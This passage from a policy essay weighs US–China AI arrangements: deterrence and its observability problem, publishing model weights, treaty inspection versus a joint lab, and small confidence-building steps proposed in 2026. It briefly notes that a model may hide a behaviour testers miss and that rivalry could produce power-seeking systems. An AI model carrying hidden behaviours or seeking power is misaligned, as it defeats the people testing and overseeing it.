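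The main criticism is that neither government could see the other's progress clearly enough. Chips and data centres are the easiest things to count, but better algorithms may matter just as much, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials. Washington could also overestimate a threat and attack a Chinese data centre meant only for a national cloud service. As an illustration, if each government reviewed the other's progress once a month, there would be 120 reviews in five years. If each review had a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 45%. Better spying might reduce the errors, but the same spies could steal the rival's methods and speed up the race.

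*Against racing to AGI* adds that deterrence works only if the important people on both sides already believe in it, and that there is always someone who doesn't. It also warns that a long stand-off could make AI more dangerous, because each country would want systems that strongly favoured it and policed its rivals, and such systems might be more inclined to seek power.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage. If so, states will threaten to sabotage each other's projects whether or not anyone adopts this as a policy, and it is sensible to make the threats more predictable. This is a good argument for agreeing on red lines, but a weaker one for relying on deterrence alone. Joint owners could make the same threat against a hidden national project. They would know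 more about each other's work than they could learn from spying, though they would still have to find the project before they could sabotage it.

### Publishing the weights

If American and Chinese developers published the weights of their best models, both countries could run them without a joint council, a shared key or permission from a host. Neither side could withdraw weights it had released. A government that broke its promise and kept a better model secret would still gain an advantage, but its rival would keep the models already released.

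Open models are also easier to check than closed ones, because researchers anywhere can download and test them. In a 2026 essay for The Wire China, Kristy Loke and the computer scientist Stephen Casper argue that this makes them a good subject for cooperation between countries that don't trust each other. They recommend starting with a technical working group that could develop common standards for the riskiest models. They don't suggest open weights as a replacement for joint ownership, and testing has limits that matter more between rivals. Chinese engineers could test an American model for months and still miss a hidden behaviour, since they wouldn't have its training data.

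Publishing the weights also gives everyone the model. The joint council could at least try to keep a model that finds router flaws away from criminals, but nobody could once its weights were online. Loke and Casper worry that a serious incident would turn the public in both countries against open models. If governments stop companies from publishing as models become more dangerous, as Abecassis and colleagues expect, open weights would stop being an option when a lead was most valuable.

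For now, the leading American companies keep their best models closed, and open models trail the frontier by three months to more than six, depending on the comparison. An American president who won't share a lead with China is unlikely to support publishing the weights of the best models, which would share that lead with everyone. Publishing the weights also wouldn't change the imbalance in chips.

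### Whether good inspection makes joint ownership unnecessary

Joint ownership seems either unnecessary or dangerous, depending on whether inspectors can reliably find a hidden national project. If they can, the two governments could sign a treaty limiting development instead of sharing a model. If they can't, a joint lab is unsafe too, because either partner could secretly build a better model.

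This conclusion is premature, because inspectors would be looking for projects of different sizes in the two cases. The treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, which a thousand H100s could reach in about a month. A secret project that hoped to overtake an advancing joint lab would probably need hundreds of thousands of chips. Inspectors might be able to find the large project but not the small one. The two governments could make the treaty easier to police by setting a higher limit, but then they would have to accept more dangerous models.

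The second half of the dilemma also needs a qualification. If inspection fails in a joint lab, the victim still has what may be the second-best model in the world and engineers who know how to improve it, whereas under a treaty that freezes development it would be left with old models. But by taking part in the joint lab, the victim has also helped to teach the cheat.

Supporters of joint ownership can reply that a shared model gives each partner something to lose. If Chinese hospitals and American power companies both relied on it, neither government would lightly risk being thrown out. The table uses the payoffs from the earlier discussion of inspection to show how much this helps. It shows how likely inspectors must be to catch a cheat for honesty to be the better choice, assuming a partner is certain the other is honest. The numbers are again invented.

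| Arrangement | Honest partner | Undetected cheat | Caught cheat | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty limits | 4 | 5 | 2 | 33% |
| Joint lab that adds a benefit of 1 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 25% |
| The same lab, if its know-how adds 2 to successful cheating | 5 | 8 | 2 | 50% |

The shared benefit lowers the detection rate needed from 33% to 25%. The reduction is no larger because a cheat loses the benefit only when caught. If the lab's know-how makes a secret project more rewarding, an increase of half a point cancels the advantage in this example, and an increase of two points makes the joint lab harder to protect than the treaty.

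The reply therefore depends on whether the partners would lose more from expulsion than they could gain from what they had learned. That is doubtful for the United States and China, since each would probably keep a national model in reserve and use its engineers' knowledge at home. Shared benefits are a good reason to want a joint lab, but they can't replace much of the inspection. Two governments that mainly want safety would do better with limits, provided they are willing to go without more advanced models.

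### Smaller steps proposed in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI supported creating a US-led international body that would include China, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Members would develop safety tests for advanced models, share information about risks and coordinate their policies on dangerous uses. OpenAI is one of the two companies that Goldstein and Salib would merge, but under OpenAI's proposal every company would keep its models. Beijing might object to American leadership, and it has since launched its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

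In July, employees of AI companies appealed for international coordination on the pace of automated AI research, but they didn't specify a mechanism for it. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the appeal, and Anthropic said it wanted the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" as soon as possible.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, offered a more concrete list before the September talks between the two governments:

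- a direct line for urgent AI safety problems
- a definition of a "genuine security threat", as distinct from commercial competition
- a working group on slowing development, with a date for its next meeting
- a commitment by both countries to publish their research on keeping AI under control
- a joint statement by the two presidents

The talks produced the incident channel but no agreed definition of an incident. The definition matters to Beijing too. Shortly before the talks, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV published a post calling for the same distinction between security threats and competition.

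The Center for American Progress thinks self-interest is enough for these steps. It suggests that the Chinese Communist Party probably worries more about an American company rushing out an uncontrollable model than about a Chinese company doing so. The United States might also benefit from publishing safety research even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could use it to avoid an accident that would harm Americans too. Steps like this are easy to take because they don't depend on what the other side does.

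Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, similarly recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own models safer for its own reasons and tells the other some of what it has learned. For example, he would share a technique even with an adversary if it made models 25% safer and only 2% more capable. He would not trade chips for Chinese promises on safety, because he thinks a half-hearted concession would achieve little. He doesn't expect talks to make either country trust the other's intentions, but they could show each country whether the other's officials understand the risks. He concedes that this approach may not be enough.

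Joint ownership would require confidence in the other side's intentions, and small steps provide it only if a government that planned to cheat would be reluctant to take them. Agreement to a hotline would be weak evidence of honesty. If honest governments would agree to one 95% of the time and dishonest ones 90% of the time, an agreement would raise Washington's confidence that Beijing was honest only from 60% to 61%. Consent to a trial inspection of a large data centre would be much stronger evidence. If 90% of honest governments would allow it but only 30% of dishonest ones, Beijing's consent would raise Washington's confidence from 60% to 82%, which is above the 67% a state needed to hold back in the earlier stag hunt.

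The most useful early steps would therefore be slightly uncomfortable, such as registering new chips or letting foreign inspectors into one commercial data centre. Scher and colleagues also want to begin with transparency measures and work up to their full treaty. But such progress can be slow. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in 1963 but did not start inspecting each other's missile sites until 1988. Small steps can also fail when countries need them. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence ministers.
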